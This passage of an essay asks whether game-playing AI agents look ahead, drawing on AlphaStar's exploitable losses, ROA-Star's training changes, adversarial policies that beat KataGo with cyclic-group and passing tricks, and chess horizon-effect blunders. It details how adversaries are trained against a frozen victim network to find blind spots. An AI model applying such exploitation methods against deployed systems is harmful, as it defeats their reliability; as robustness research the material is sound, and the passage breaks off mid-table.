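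It follows that AlphaStar should lack a decent response to any strategy that did not arise in its league, and that it should be poor at conditional plans of the form "if I scout this, I do that". The post uses the second prediction to explain the results with Zerg, a race that depends on such plans at a high level. AlphaStar's Zerg agents settled for early attacks that are easy to stop if the opponent expects them. Its Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practiced against a Zerg opponent who survives into the late game, and the Terran agent later failed at that stage against Serral.

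The replies focused on the argument's step from how AlphaStar learned to what it computes when it plays. One commenter pointed to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, whose policy network still plays at a professional level with search turned off, even in positions that never came up in training. The commenter asked how this differs from the reasoning AlphaStar supposedly lacks. Reasoning about consequences is a kind of computation, and training might produce it without anyone building it in, although that could take a very long time.

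Others replied that the Go network had a better training signal. It learned from the results of a tree search, which examined many continuations that were never played, whereas AlphaStar learned only from games that took place. One commenter thought this mattered most for simple tricks, which strong players refute so easily that they rarely appear in serious games. A search would find the refutation anyway, and the network could learn it. The first commenter answered that the Go network, too, had trained only on positions from actual games, and that search had made learning faster and more stable but not fundamentally different. KataGo's losses to a simple trick suggest that learning from search does not reliably prevent such weaknesses.

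The replies show that training could in principle produce look-ahead inside a network, but not that it did so in AlphaStar. Good play in unfamiliar positions does not settle whether AlphaStar looks ahead, just as it does not for the searchless chess program of Ruoss and colleagues.

Claims about how AlphaStar responds to its opponents were also hard to verify by watching its games. One commenter wrote that it scouted enemy units but never enemy buildings, then withdrew the claim after its developers showed a game in which it checked for a specific building.

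After the Serral games, orthonormal retracted only the claim that DeepMind had given up on beating the best players. Orthonormal still considered AlphaStar a major advance for reinforcement learning but no real advance in causal reasoning. When the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, orthonormal judged that neither system seemed to have anything like a causal model.

### A repair that adds no look-ahead

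Huang and colleagues built ROA-Star by changing AlphaStar's training in two ways. Like AlphaStar, it plays without a tree search. If cannon rushes beat AlphaStar because it could not plan, they should have beaten ROA-Star too, unless something else made up for its lack of a planner.

Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses as the main agent grew stronger. They suggest that exploring so many possible strategies freely had become too hard. The first change in ROA-Star was to give most exploiters a particular strategy to pursue. Some start from the current main agent and refine one of its most successful strategies, to expose mistakes in detailed control. Others start from the imitation policy and practice strategies that the main agent carries out badly, to expose gaps in its knowledge. These exploiters earn a reward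 for each correct step of the build order up to the first mistake. On six unusual build orders, they reached the final step correctly 50 to 80 percent of the time, while exploiters trained with AlphaStar's reward scheme never did.

The other change was opponent modeling. A separate network learns to use the visible enemy units and buildings to predict what is hidden, including the number of unseen units and buildings, the technologies the opponent is researching and whether important buildings stand outside the opponent's base. The agent receives this network's summary as an extra input. Every 30 seconds in training, the agent receives a reward if the predictions have become more accurate, which encourages it to scout.

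After ten days of training, Huang and colleagues had the main agents of ROA-Star and the rebuilt AlphaStar play every agent in both leagues:

| Win rate | AlphaStar (rebuilt) | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all opponents | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

Opponent modeling alone also helped, raising the win rate from 22 to 52 percent against an opponent that always used the same strategy based on Stalkers, a Protoss ground unit.

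Three professionals, encouraged to look for weaknesses, then played 20 games each against the fully trained agent. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60. It started ahead of all three, and its win rate fell as they learned how it played, but none of them found a strategy that kept working. Huang and colleagues also published a video in which ROA-Star defeats a professional's cannon rush by scouting it and responding quickly. All these games were Protoss against Protoss on one map.

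ROA-Star's opponent model estimates what the opponent has now, not what would happen after each action the agent might take. The repair was therefore better information and more varied practice. A planner might have managed without the extra practice, so look-ahead might still have helped AlphaStar. But two agents without explicit search differed greatly in how easily an unusual strategy could beat them, so the cannon rush losses are poor evidence about planning and much better evidence of gaps in AlphaStar's training.

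Huang and colleagues also recorded the internal memory of the rebuilt AlphaStar against four different opponents and plotted it in two dimensions. The points for the four opponents overlapped throughout the game, while the output of ROA-Star's opponent model formed distinct groups by the sixth minute. This fits the complaint that AlphaStar barely responded to its opponent's strategy. The evidence is weak, though, because a two-dimensional plot can hide information that a probe, a small classifier trained to read out one quantity, would find. The comparison also favors ROA-Star because its opponent model was trained specifically to predict the opponent.

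Agents trained to be more robust can still lose to simple tricks. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports fighting-game experiments in which league training made it harder for opponents trained against the agents to exploit them. Human players could still beat the agents rather consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

### Which losses count against look-ahead

The walled-in units are stronger evidence against planning than the cannon rushes. To foresee that mistake, an agent only needs to predict its own buildings a few seconds ahead, without guessing at hidden information or an opponent's moves. Almost any planner that considered where its buildings went would notice that rebuilding the factory closes the gap. The failure therefore suggests that this version of AlphaStar did not look ahead when it placed buildings, though it might still have done so in combat. orthonormal's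 explanation, which fits a learned policy, is that the position of any single building rarely decides a game, so an agent rewarded only at the end learns little about where to put each one, even though the whole layout matters a great deal.

The loss to Serral is harder to interpret, because a policy that had never faced a strong late-game Zerg army would keep making the wrong units, but so would a planner whose predictions about such armies were wrong. AlphaStar's victories are just as ambiguous. AI Impacts concluded that either AI could do long-term planning, or some tasks that seem to require long-term planning don't actually require it.

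Recent work supports the second possibility. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had AI coding agents write StarCraft II programs that then played without consulting any AI model. Three programs written by the model GPT-6 Astra played 16 test games each against the strongest built-in opponent, which is allowed to cheat, and won 16, 5 and 12 of them. The model did its reasoning before the games began, although it could have written some look-ahead into the programs.

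Aimless behavior can be misleading. In one case, a program won a game only just before the time limit because its army kept wandering around the map. The coding agent found that the program's list of known enemy buildings was empty, so the army had nothing to attack. After the coding agent added a systematic sweep of the map, the program won the same scenario in 67 percent less time.

The range of opponents faced in preparation also matters for programs of this kind. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave nine language models an hour each to write a program that plays the original StarCraft. The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the seven strongest opponents available. Even so, the best model's programs won only 7 percent of their games against the top three human-written programs.

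Adding look-ahead to an agent that lacks it shows more directly what look-ahead contributes. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that plays the game. The model proposes an action, a second network predicts the situation five seconds later, and the model then keeps or changes its choice. In one example, the model proposed a building that increases the number of units a player can have. The second network predicted that the building would use up most of the player's resources while there was still room for 18 more units, so the model trained a worker instead. Adding look-ahead raised the win rate against the built-in opponent by 30, 15 and 30 percentage points at three levels of difficulty.

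This short look-ahead would not necessarily stop a cannon rush. The second network predicted the player's own resources and construction far better than a baseline that assumed nothing would change, but it was slightly worse than that baseline at predicting the positions of enemy units.

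## Go: a program that searches is beaten by one trick

It is hard to tell whether AlphaStar looked ahead, because any look-ahead would have to be hidden inside its network. The Go program KataGo, by contrast, looks ahead by explicit search, and we can check its settings to see whether search is on. With search on, KataGo plans in Bush and colleagues' sense. If it still loses game after game to one trick, repeated losses cannot prove that an agent doesn't plan.

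Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays as well as a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it searches with about 128 or more visits per move.

### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones.

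A group enclosed by the opponent can survive by breaking out, capturing some of the enclosing stones, or making two "eyes", which are separate empty spaces inside the group. The opponent can't fill both eyes at once, so a group with two eyes is permanently safe. Players call a group dead if it can't avoid capture. They often leave dead groups on the board because finishing the capture would waste moves.

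A player may also pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

Most groups of stones form a line or a branching tree. Occasionally the stones form a closed loop around enemy stones, which is called a cyclic group. The same rules apply to it as to any other group, and most human players have no special trouble with it.

### The cyclic attack, move by move

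The attacker places a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a loop of stones. The attacker then surrounds the loop from outside and fills its liberties to capture it. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team analyzed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. White, the adversary, opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The estimate was reasonable, because a strong human playing Black would also have had a large advantage.

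At move 20, White began building a small square group in the top left that any good player would consider dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and left the center to Black. At move 74 it started using the "dead" stones to help encircle Black, and over more than 100 moves it closed in on the loop of black stones that had formed around that group.

Black could have saved the loop at any time before move 189 with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but KataGo played elsewhere. After that, nothing could save the loop, and Black had no chance to recover in the remaining 109 moves.

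KataGo badly misjudges these positions. It typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates of the same games change much more slowly.

### Training an opponent for one victim

Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2020, against simulated robots that were well below human skill. Timbers and colleagues later trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero in 90 percent of Go games when the copy did not search and in 65 percent when it searched with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues' estimates of that copy's strength range from about 300th among human players to slightly above the best. They chose KataGo partly to remove this uncertainty.

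The adversary trains much like AlphaZero, except that it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Its search also has to be different. A program training against itself can use its own policy network to predict its opponent's replies, but an adversary that did this would predict that KataGo plays like the adversary. Instead, at KataGo's turns in the search tree, the adversary picks a move from KataGo's policy network. This requires running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not reading its parameters.

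The basic version of this search treats KataGo as if it were not searching. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

An adversary that began with random play would lose every game to a strong KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early KataGo network that played without search. When it won more than half its games, they moved it to a later network. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

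After 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by surrounding a large group that was nearly out of liberties, but it won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At around 270 million steps, it switched mainly to the cyclic attack. It began to win consistently against KataGo with more search only near 500 million steps, by setting traps that took more moves to close. Because the final attack came from long training to find something that works, its success is only weak evidence against planning.

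### Win rates as the search grows

Wang and colleagues' first adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. They added a rule that forbids early passes and trained the cyclic adversary against KataGo with this rule, then tested it both with and without the rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | On | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Off | 1,000 | 100% |
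| 4,096 | On | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Off | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Off | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Off | 50 | 72% |

Search helps, but not much for the computing time it takes. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two results are less precise than the others. With 50 games each, their 95 percent confidence intervals are about 69 to 91 percent and about 58 to 84 percent, so the drop between them could be chance. Wang and colleagues also ran the largest searches on many processor threads at once, which usually makes a search of a given size somewhat weaker.

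In each of ten games that the adversary lost, it induced a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four of them, it could have captured the loop but failed to, sometimes because it modeled KataGo as not searching and not defending. In the other six, KataGo broke out before the adversary had a clear chance to capture. Even these escapes don't show that KataGo recognized the danger, because the same moves were also ordinary ways to finish a winning game.

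The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the team beat it with both colors, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also let the public play it for a month on the Go server KGS. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. It therefore did not beat KataGo by being better at looking ahead in general. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move did not help it.

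People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. He beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. He also beat that bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attack therefore does not depend on one exact sequence of moves or on an arrangement of stones that only a computer could find.

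The weakness extends beyond KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the attack, a member of the team noted that someone who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-ranked human would be rated among the best 250 players, yet this adversary loses to weak amateurs. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and others have reproduced the attack against several more programs.

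### The passing trick

The earlier adversary exploited the scoring rules. It took one corner of the board and left a few stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them before counting. The automatic scoring left them on the board, so KataGo got no points for the area around them. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

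Wang and colleagues had disabled KataGo's options for human-style play, and it had trained under the scoring rules used in these games. Both facts count against some observers' view that it was merely following human customs. In a sample of 250 games against KataGo without search, the network predicted after its final move that it would win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

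This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even an opponent that placed stones at random won every game against one earlier KataGo network that played without search. Searching with four visits per move made that network much harder to beat.

A small search should help, because the danger is only two moves away. If the program searches the sequence where it passes and then the opponent passes, it reaches the end of the game and can compute the exact score from the rules, without the value network. With eight visits, KataGo lost only 15 percent of its games against the passing adversary.

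But this adversary chose its moves as if KataGo did not search. When Wang and colleagues had it simulate KataGo's search, it won 88 percent of games against KataGo at the same eight visits. Much of the apparent benefit of look-ahead had come from the fact that the adversary modeled KataGo incorrectly.

Even when the adversary simulated its opponent's search, its win rate fell to 8 percent at 16 visits and to zero at 32 or more. Eight visits may be too few to reach the branch in which both players pass, while a few dozen are usually enough.

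The passing trick stops working when search is added, and missing look-ahead is largely the cause, because trying one short sequence exposes the mistake. But the result at eight visits shows two problems with using search as a general test of whether a failure comes from missing look-ahead. An agent with a very small search can still fail even though it is planning, and a failure can become rarer because the attacker prepared for a different opponent. A fair test would let the attacker adapt to the search before anyone compares the win rates.

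With the rule against early passes, KataGo won all 1,600 test games against the passing adversary, which is evidence that early passes had caused its losses. But the rule also forced KataGo to play in some standoffs where whoever plays first loses stones and passing is best. Another adversary learned to create these positions, but it lost to KataGo without the rule. A repeated failure can therefore come from code that overrides the search after it has finished.

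### How the network misjudges a loop

David Wu, who created KataGo, explained in the same LessWrong discussion why loops might be a problem. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each point on the board received information only from its immediate neighbors at each layer. Information about a distant stone had to pass through many layers to reach it.

A network like this could count a group's liberties by passing totals along the stones. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbor and has one liberty of its own would pass a count of four to the west. This works for a line or a tree, because the totals never return to a stone that has already contributed. In a loop they do return, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times, which makes a group that is about to run out of liberties look very safe.

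To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included. That takes more capacity and is harder to learn. Wu thinks that large loops whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, so the simpler method almost always works and training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions. When he broke the loop but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment went away, so surrounded groups in general are not the problem. He was more than 70 percent confident that a convolutional network and too few examples were together the main cause, but he had not confirmed that the network counts liberties this way.

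Wang and colleagues looked for traces of the error inside the network. They made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, with a complete loop in one and a broken loop in the other. The best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. They then compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, without running any search.

The researchers saw no comparable difference up to layer 25 of about 40. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (board-sized maps of numbers) differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on cyclic positions. These channels showed nothing unusual when the researchers moved an irrelevant stone in a position where the loop was already broken.

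This is good evidence that the network responds to the loop itself. It doesn't establish that these channels cause the mistake, because Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations improved KataGo's judgment. They also found that the two networks began to differ noticeably before layer 26, so the error may start earlier. The comparison does establish that something goes wrong before any search begins. The search then uses that faulty evaluation to compare possible moves.

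### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of the program's training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6 percent of games against a new network without search and none of 400 games with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 percent at 100,000. It still won by capturing a loop, but on the side of the board instead of in the corner.

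In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested whether this defense and two others could stop newly trained adversaries. They first attacked KataGo networks that had trained on cyclic positions for more than twice as long. One adversary won 65 percent of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023 at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from that adversary's games to the training data, but another adversary, which used a larger, more elongated loop, then won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

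They also found a "gift" attack that doesn't involve loops. In it, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. The lost exchange revives one of the adversary's dead groups. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a typical game in which KataGo leads for more than 100 moves before this happens.

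The gift attack won 91 percent of games against the 2023 network at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The attack worked less well against larger searches.

KataGo's developer found that the network's raw predictions in gift attack positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The rule almost never affects the right move in normal games, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these results, suspected that the new attacks worked by delaying the disaster until it was too many steps away for the network to notice, but the gift attack takes only two or three moves.

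The gift attack therefore suggests that shallow mistakes are weaker evidence that an agent isn't looking ahead than they seem. The program examined 512 positions before each move, yet in most games it made a blunder that a person could refute by looking two or three moves ahead.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the original adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this nine times. Each round added one new attacker, whereas AlphaStar's league used many kinds of opponents. KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, usually more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits. But the final adversary won 42 percent of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

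They then trained a separate adversary from an early starting point, without access to any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. Its training took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train its victim, and it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. All the effective attacks in this experiment used loops, but the loops differed in size, location and the stones inside. The networks had to learn these differences almost case by case, although people find them minor.

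The last defense tested Wu's idea about convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant points on the board, and trained it from scratch on games against itself. At 32,768 visits, the resulting program was about as good as the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. An adapted cyclic adversary still beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits.

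Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it might still make loops harder to learn. Wu's other suggestion, that the program saw too few examples, fits the new result better. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot is unlikely to discover it. They add that a much deeper transformer might do better.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. According to Tseng and colleagues, this type of network handles cyclic positions better than a similar convolutional one but still makes mistakes on some.

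KataGo received transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger play from the same amount of search and fewer errors in complicated fights, but doesn't mention cyclic groups. Stronger average play did not protect earlier networks, so only a new adversary trained against these networks could show whether the weakness is gone.

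In these experiments, adversaries won from zero to more than 90 percent of their games against victims that used tree search, depending on what the victims' networks were trained on and how the adversaries were trained. If each loss showed that KataGo could not look ahead, then KataGo would have gained the ability to plan when it beat an old adversary and lost it again when a new one beat it.

### What one loss says about search

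KataGo also makes it possible to replace the illustrative probabilities used earlier with measured ones. Suppose an observer knows that KataGo is running either without search or with a particular number of visits, and considers the two equally likely. The observer then watches it lose one game. If the attacker wins all its games against KataGo without search and a share $w$ of its games against KataGo with search, Bayes' rule gives

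$$P(\text{no search} \mid \text{loss}) = \frac{1}{1 + w}.$$

The results for KataGo without the passing rule are:

| Attack | KataGo's visits if searching | Win rate against search ($w$) | Probability of no search after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, assuming no search | 8 | 15% | 87% |
| Passing, simulating the search | 8 | 88% | 53% |
| Passing, simulating the search | 16 | 8% | 93% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 51% |
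| Cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 58% |

A loss to the cyclic attack is very weak evidence about whether the program is searching. A loss to the passing trick can be strong evidence that the search is off, but only if the search, when on, would be large enough to find the refutation. The first two rows concern the same victim, so the difference between them comes entirely from the attacker.

These numbers apply to one network at two known settings, so they can't be carried over directly to an agent whose inner workings are unknown. But KataGo was certainly planning at 4,096 visits and still lost 973 of 1,000 games to the same trick. This one counterexample is enough to show that an agent can be planning even if the same trick beats it repeatedly.

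KataGo's mistake began in its stored part, which evaluated loops incorrectly, so the observers who suspected stored responses were right about where the mistake began. But KataGo still used those faulty evaluations to compare possible futures, and it chose its move from the comparison.

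## How an agent that looks ahead can still blunder

KataGo lost to the cyclic attack because its network misjudged loops, but planners can also blunder for other reasons. A planner's model of its environment can be wrong, or its search can stop too early or leave out the critical line. A program can also find the right move and then play another, though that error comes after the look-ahead. Any of these errors can make a planner lose repeatedly, and the losses look different depending on the cause.

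### A wrong model

In chess and Go, the rules specify exactly what each move does to the board. A robot usually has to learn a model of its surroundings from data, and the model will be wrong in places. Planning can make this problem worse because a planner looks for the actions with the best predicted outcome, and an action may look best only because the model overestimates its outcome.

Suppose a robot has 1,000 possible plans. Its model correctly predicts that 999 of them are worth between 1 and 5 points, but it predicts 10 points for the last plan, which is worth nothing. The robot has a 1 percent chance of choosing the worthless plan if it examines 10 plans at random, but will certainly choose it if it examines all 1,000.

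Some planners improve a plan over many rounds, using a learned model to predict the results. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often these planners replace a plan that would have worked with one that fails. Among problems that the plan from at least one round would have solved, the final plan failed on 52 percent in one setting and 7 percent in another. Limiting the size of the actions reduced these figures to 37 and 1 percent. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which the real results got worse from round to round while the predicted results stayed high.

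In a board game, an agent's model of its opponent can be wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games in which their adversary played KataGo at a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine, five of them by blundering in a winning position. Its search had predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. The researchers then reran the five positions, keeping the adversary's own search at 600 visits but having it simulate some search by KataGo. The adversary found the right move in two positions with 10 simulated visits, in four with 10,000, and in all five with 100,000.

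### A wrong evaluation

Suppose the model is perfect but the evaluation is not. In a simplified version of the cyclic attack, Black can either defend a loop of stones or play elsewhere. If Black plays elsewhere, White can capture the loop on the sixth half-move (a half-move is one turn by one player), whatever Black does in between. The value network estimates Black's chance of winning. It gives 0.98 to every position after the defense. After the other move, it gives 0.99 while the loop is still on the board and 0.01 once the loop is gone.

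The program searches every line to a fixed depth. It assumes that Black picks the highest value at each turn and White the lowest:

| Search depth in half-moves | Value of playing elsewhere | Value of defending | Move chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Elsewhere |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Defend |

Searching five half-moves ahead instead of one doesn't help, because the network makes the same mistake in every final position. With 200 legal moves per turn, the deeper search compares 1.6 billion final positions after Black plays elsewhere, and the network scores all of them 0.99.

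If the program searches five half-moves deep, it plays elsewhere and White replies. The capture is now four half-moves away, so the next search finds it and the estimate falls from 0.99 to 0.01. By then Black can no longer save the loop. An observer would see the estimate stay high for a long time and then suddenly drop, as in KataGo's games against the cyclic adversary.

Monte Carlo tree search can need even more than this, because it averages the results of its visits. Suppose 1,000 visits follow the move elsewhere and five of them reach the capture. The average is still 0.985, higher than the value of defending. The program changes its preference only when slightly more than 1 percent of the visits reach the capture. Finding the capture draws more visits to it, but the earlier results stay in the average. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial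 Search Methods*, found that averaging can mean a search needs a lot of computation to recover from poor early choices.

### Too little depth and the horizon effect

A search that stops too soon can miss a trap. It can also produce a stranger error, which the chess programmer Hans Berliner named the horizon effect. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he traced it to the interaction between a program's evaluation and its rules for ending the search. If a loss lies beyond the last position the program examines, it has no effect on the program's choice. The program may therefore sacrifice material to delay an unavoidable loss past that point.

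Berliner's *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974) gives an example in which White is about to lose a bishop. A black pawn attacks it, and if the bishop retreats, another pawn will advance and trap it. The program looks three half-moves ahead and then checks whether any captures would change the result.

1. If White retreats the bishop at once, Black traps it on the second half-move. White makes some other move, and the check for captures finds that the bishop is lost.
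2. If White first pushes a pawn to attack a black knight, Black takes the pawn and White then retreats the bishop. The three half-moves are used up. Black's trapping move is not a capture, so the program does not consider it, and White appears to have lost only a pawn.

The program therefore gives up the pawn. On its next turn, the bishop is still threatened, so the program delays the loss again by giving up a rook for a black bishop. Black recaptures, and White's bishop again appears safe. In the usual chess values (one point for a pawn, three for a bishop and five for a rook), White has now lost three points and will still lose the bishop. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

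Programmers tried to prevent this by searching the preferred line two half-moves further. That exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out, but not a longer one. Berliner concluded that merely moving the horizon could not solve the problem. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still called the problem an unresolved defect of chess programs.

Berliner also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes an advantage too early or gets one that won't last. In one position, White would like a knight on a strong central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn move. A program that searches five half-moves ahead exchanges pawns and rooks first, so that the knight arrives on the last half-move of the search and appears to stay there. After Black's next move, the program finds the problem, but it can't take back the exchanges.

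### Why the horizon effect is evidence of look-ahead

Giving up the pawn in Berliner's position makes sense only as the result of comparing predicted futures, one in which the bishop is lost before the search ends and one in which it isn't, because nothing in the position itself makes the sacrifice attractive. An agent that did not look ahead would have no particular reason to start sacrificing material just as a loss came within three half-moves. This failure is therefore more likely with planning than without it, so by Bayes' rule it should raise an observer's probability that the agent plans.

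The evidence is strongest if the timing of the sacrifices changes with the depth of the search. A deeper search would find the threat to the bishop earlier, so the delaying moves should start earlier too. Without this test, the sacrifices could also come from a network that doesn't search but was trained to copy the moves of a program that does.

People learned to cause these errors deliberately. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, first published in 1983, Friedel (2020) describes a position in which Black's knight is trapped in the corner next to the white king. If White takes the knight, Black's king goes to help its pawns, and Black wins. Friedel, playing White against a popular chess computer of the time, moved his king away instead.

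The computer searched the winning king march, but in that line White now came back and captured the knight within the computer's search depth. Giving up a pawn delayed the capture past that depth, so the computer gave one up. Friedel took it, then moved his bishop away to set up the same problem again. The computer gave up a second pawn, which was enough for a draw.

Friedel's trick worked because the computer looked ahead. A program that did no search and just followed a stored rule such as "bring the king to the pawns" would have won. People who saw only the result could easily have taken it as proof that the computer didn't look ahead.

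In the 1990s and early 2000s, strong players used a slower form of the same idea. They looked for advantages that would matter only after more moves than the program could search, such as a pawn that would become dangerous in the endgame. They also avoided exchanging pieces, because a program can search further on an emptier board. Short traps almost never worked, because the program would find them.

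Another tactic was to play unusual openings so that the program couldn't use its book of stored opening moves. Garry Kasparov tried this against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but it backfired. Deep Blue could still search for moves without its book.

### Branches the search never examines

The chess programs of that period examined nearly every move to some depth. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its visits on moves that look promising, which lets it search them much deeper but can make it miss a short trap. Berliner's own program made a similar trade in 1974. It regularly searched ten half-moves deep when the best programs searched five, but it failed on some problems that a shallow search of every move would have solved.

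This trade worked badly in chess before programs had neural networks to guide the search. Ramanujan and colleagues gave a Monte Carlo search 50,000 iterations per move and the evaluation function of the program GNU Chess. The search played only about as well as one that examined every move to a depth of two with the same evaluation function. They also compared searches to depths of two and eight in 50 grandmaster games. In 52 percent of the games, the two searches gave significantly different values for the best move at least once, so short tactical traps are common even in expert play.

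A simplified version of the rule used by AlphaZero and KataGo shows how a move can go unexamined. At each position $s$, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found so far for move $a$ in position $s$, or a default value if it has not tried the move. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move. $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the position, and $n(s,a)$ is the number of those visits in which the search chose the move. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favors moves it has rarely tried.

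Suppose the best response in a position has a prior of 0.001 because the policy network almost never expects it. The search has not tried it, so $n=0$, and its default value is 0.2 below the average value of the current favorite. With $c=1$, the bonus has to make up the gap:

$$0.001\sqrt{N} > 0.2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N > 200^2 = 40{,}000.$$

Once the favorite's small bonus is included, the search first tries the move after about 42,000 visits to that position. A search with a budget of 4,096 visits would never try it, or any other move with the same gap and a prior below about 0.003.

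If the move's strength becomes clear only several moves later, the first visit may return the same low value. The bonus is then halved, so the second visit comes when $N$ is about 160,000 and the tenth when it is about 4 million. If the neglected move is an opponent's reply deep in the tree, $N$ counts only the visits that reach that position, so the total search has to be larger still.

Real programs are more complicated. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo's default value for an untried move is the average value of the current position minus a penalty that grows with the total prior of the moves already tried. The original AlphaGo did not use this penalty. KataGo also chooses its final move at random, favoring the moves with the most visits, so a good move usually needs many visits before the program will play it. The figure of 40,000 is therefore only an illustration, but the number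 of visits needed does depend on the prior: with the other numbers fixed, a prior ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many visits.

A famous example may be AlphaGo's only loss to the Go champion Lee Sedol, in the fourth game of their 2016 match. Lee's move 78 surprised the commentators. In the forum post *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Uberdude recalls an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo had given this move a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. With the gap and constant used above, the search would need about 4 million visits to the position to try such a move once.

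But the low prior can't be the whole explanation. Once Lee had played the move, AlphaGo's next search started from the new position, so the prior no longer mattered. Even so, WGBH's *After Three Losses Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying the value network's estimate was still around 70 percent at move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. Either the network misjudged the new position, or the search also missed important later moves.

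AlphaGo then played a series of very bad moves. Monte Carlo programs often do this when they are behind, and SmartGo's *Wishful Thinking* explains why. When the program considers a threat that the opponent can easily answer, the search finds the answer but also spends some visits on lines where the opponent plays elsewhere and the threat succeeds. Those lines raise the threat's average score, so a pointless threat can look better than a quiet move. Like the horizon effect, this mistake comes from the way the program compares futures, although an observer might think it had stopped planning.

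### What a larger search budget changes

If an observer can change how much an agent searches, the four causes predict different results:

| Cause | As the search budget grows | What should help at the same budget |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Little or no improvement, and possibly worse results | A more accurate model |
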